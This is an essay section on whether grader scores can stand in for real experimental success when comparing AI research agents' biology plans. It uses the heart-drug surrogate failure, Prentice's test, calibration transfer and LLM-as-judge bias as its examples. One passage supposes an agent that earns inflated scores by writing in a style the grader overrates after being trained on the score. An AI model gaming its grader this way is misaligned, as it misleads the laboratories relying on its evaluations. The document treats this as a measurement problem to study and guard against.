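One of the best-known failures of a surrogate measure involved extra heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, but nobody knew whether suppressing the beats would save lives. The researchers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, more than double the rate among those taking a placebo (26 of 743), according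 to NEJM Journal Watch.

Extra heartbeats did predict death, so they would have passed as a surrogate in a study that only measured the correlation. But the correlation came from comparing patients with each other, and doctors needed to know what would happen when a drug changed the beats.

A developer who replaces one research agent with another is in the doctors' position. In this invented example, a laboratory runs 100 plans from each of two agents:

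| | Agent A: plans | Agent A: succeeded | Agent B: plans | Agent B: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 30 | 15 (50%) | 70 | 21 (30%) |
| Low score | 70 | 14 (20%) | 30 | 3 (10%) |
| **All** | **100** | **29 (29%)** | **100** | **24 (24%)** |

Plans with high scores succeed more often, both within each agent and when the two agents' plans are pooled, where the correlation between score and success is about 0.22. Yet agent B gets far more high scores than the other agent and succeeds less often. It might write in a style that the grader overrates, for instance because its developer trained it on the score. The score is therefore useful for choosing among one agent's plans, but it ranks the two agents in the wrong order.

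The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for surrogates in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* puts the test's central condition more plainly, saying that the surrogate must account for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. For plans, this means that two with the same score should be equally likely to succeed, whichever agent wrote them. The example fails the test because a high-scoring plan has a 50% chance of success if agent A wrote it and a 30% chance if agent B did.

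Passing Prentice's test isn't enough either. Schultzberg (2026) proves in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that the condition can hold within every comparison even when gains in the score don't predict gains in the outcome across comparisons. This could happen if a new version of an agent writes more detailed plans, and the extra detail helps in cell culture but causes delays and errors in animal work. Schultzberg argues that developers should instead check, across many past changes to a system, whether those that raised the score also raised the real outcome.

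Schultzberg works on products at Spotify, where live tests are cheap enough to make this possible. But in 183 past experiments from the website Upworthy, the link between the two kinds of gain was so weak that every change needed a live test under Schultzberg's decision rule. In biology, testing 20 versions of an agent with 50 plans each would take 1,000 experiments and yield only 20 data points about the score.

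A laboratory choosing between two agents would do better to run both on the same research questions. About 50 plans from each are enough to detect a large difference, such as 40% versus 15%. Detecting the difference between 29% and 24% would take about 1,200 plans from each.

Scoring more plans can't replace these experiments, because it shrinks the margin of error without removing a grader's bias towards one agent. Arawjo found that, for numerical scores, tests run directly on a model grader's marks gave the most false positives when the grader agreed almost perfectly with people. This is probably because such a grader has little random error, so even a small bias can make the difference between agents statistically significant.

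### Moving a calibration to a new agent or field

Experiments are expensive, so a laboratory that has calibrated a score on one agent will want to reuse the calibration on the next. With agent A's success rates of 50% and 20%, it would predict agent B's overall success rate as

(0.7 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.41,

when the true rate is 0.24.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) recommends checking the calibration on a small sample from each new system. The evaluator compares predicted and actual results, and if the average gap isn't close to zero, the old calibration no longer applies. In a test on five versions of a chatbot, a calibration from one version worked for three others but failed on the last, a deliberately unhelpful one, and the check detected the failure. GPT-5 supplied the "true" scores, so the test shows that a cheap grader can substitute for a more expensive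 one, which is much easier than predicting what cells will do.

This check is a good idea, but in biology it may take as many experiments as a new calibration. Detecting agent B's gap of 0.17 with 80% power takes about 50 experiments. With 15, the laboratory would miss the gap about two times in three, so passing a small check is weak evidence that the calibration still holds.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example of the harm from using one calibration for two models. Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B answered multiple-choice biology questions, and a third model, Mistral Large, graded their answers. Fiedler measured how well it graded with Youden's J, which is the share of right answers the grader passes plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1. A grader that grades at random scores 0. Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but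 only 0.09 on Gemma's. In one of the study's comparisons, using a single calibration for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

A new field can break a calibration even if the grader works equally well there. Suppose that 60% of the plans that would succeed get a high score, and so do 40% of those that would fail. In a field where 30% of plans succeed, a high-scoring plan has a

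(0.6 × 0.3) / ((0.6 × 0.3) + (0.4 × 0.7)) ≈ 0.39

chance of success. Where only 5% succeed, the same calculation gives 0.07. The score may still rank plans equally well in both fields, but a laboratory that carried over the 39% would be badly disappointed.

Safety evaluators face the hardest version of this problem, because they can't check a calibration from harmless experiments without running dangerous ones.

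Failures don't automatically carry over either, so a score that misjudges one agent's plans may still be useful for judging another's. Similarly, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the heart trial's result to patients with quite different conditions.

### Reducing the cost

Some validation studies are much cheaper than others. If 50 plans differ only in which compound they test on liver cells, the laboratory can run them together. Testing each compound at six concentrations, with three wells per concentration, would take 900 wells. These would fit on three 384-well plates, with 252 wells left for shared controls, so running the full set on three separate days would take nine plates. But all 50 plans have the same design, so this study could show only whether better compounds get higher scores.

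The laboratory could check whether the score identifies good designs by using compounds whose effects it already knows. Researchers would test each agent's design on one compound that reduces fat and one that only kills cells, and record whether the design leads to the right conclusion about both. A plan without a toxicity check would probably fail. This takes more work per plan, but whether the hypothesis is true no longer affects the result, so a smaller sample may be enough.

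A laboratory can also collect the evidence gradually during its normal work. Schultzberg warns that once an organisation acts on a score, it no longer learns how the options it rejected would have turned out, and recommends testing a random fraction of them. A laboratory could reserve one experiment in ten for plans it would otherwise have rejected.

### Linking each result to its hypothesis

This only works if the laboratory can still find the original plan and its score when the result arrives, perhaps months later. Marinka Zitnik and colleagues describe the loop from hypothesis to experiment and back as still often anecdotal. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, they propose that scientists choose which experiments to run while an AI system keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. The system would also review its hypotheses as results accumulate.

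A record of experiments would be valuable for calibrating scores if, along with hypotheses and results, it included the exact plan the grader scored, the score, the grader's version, any changes made at the bench, and whether any failure was due to execution. It should also list the plans that nobody ran.

The most important addition to the record is each plan's chance of being chosen for an experiment. If the laboratory runs a random 20% of its high-scoring plans and 2% of its low-scoring ones, each high-scoring result represents five plans and each low-scoring result represents 50. The evaluator can use those weights to estimate success rates for the whole pool, although a few low-scoring results will strongly affect the estimate. If scientists choose every experiment by judgement, as Zitnik and colleagues' proposal would allow, nobody knows those chances. Even with a complete record, the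 evaluator would have to guess how the plans they passed over would have done.
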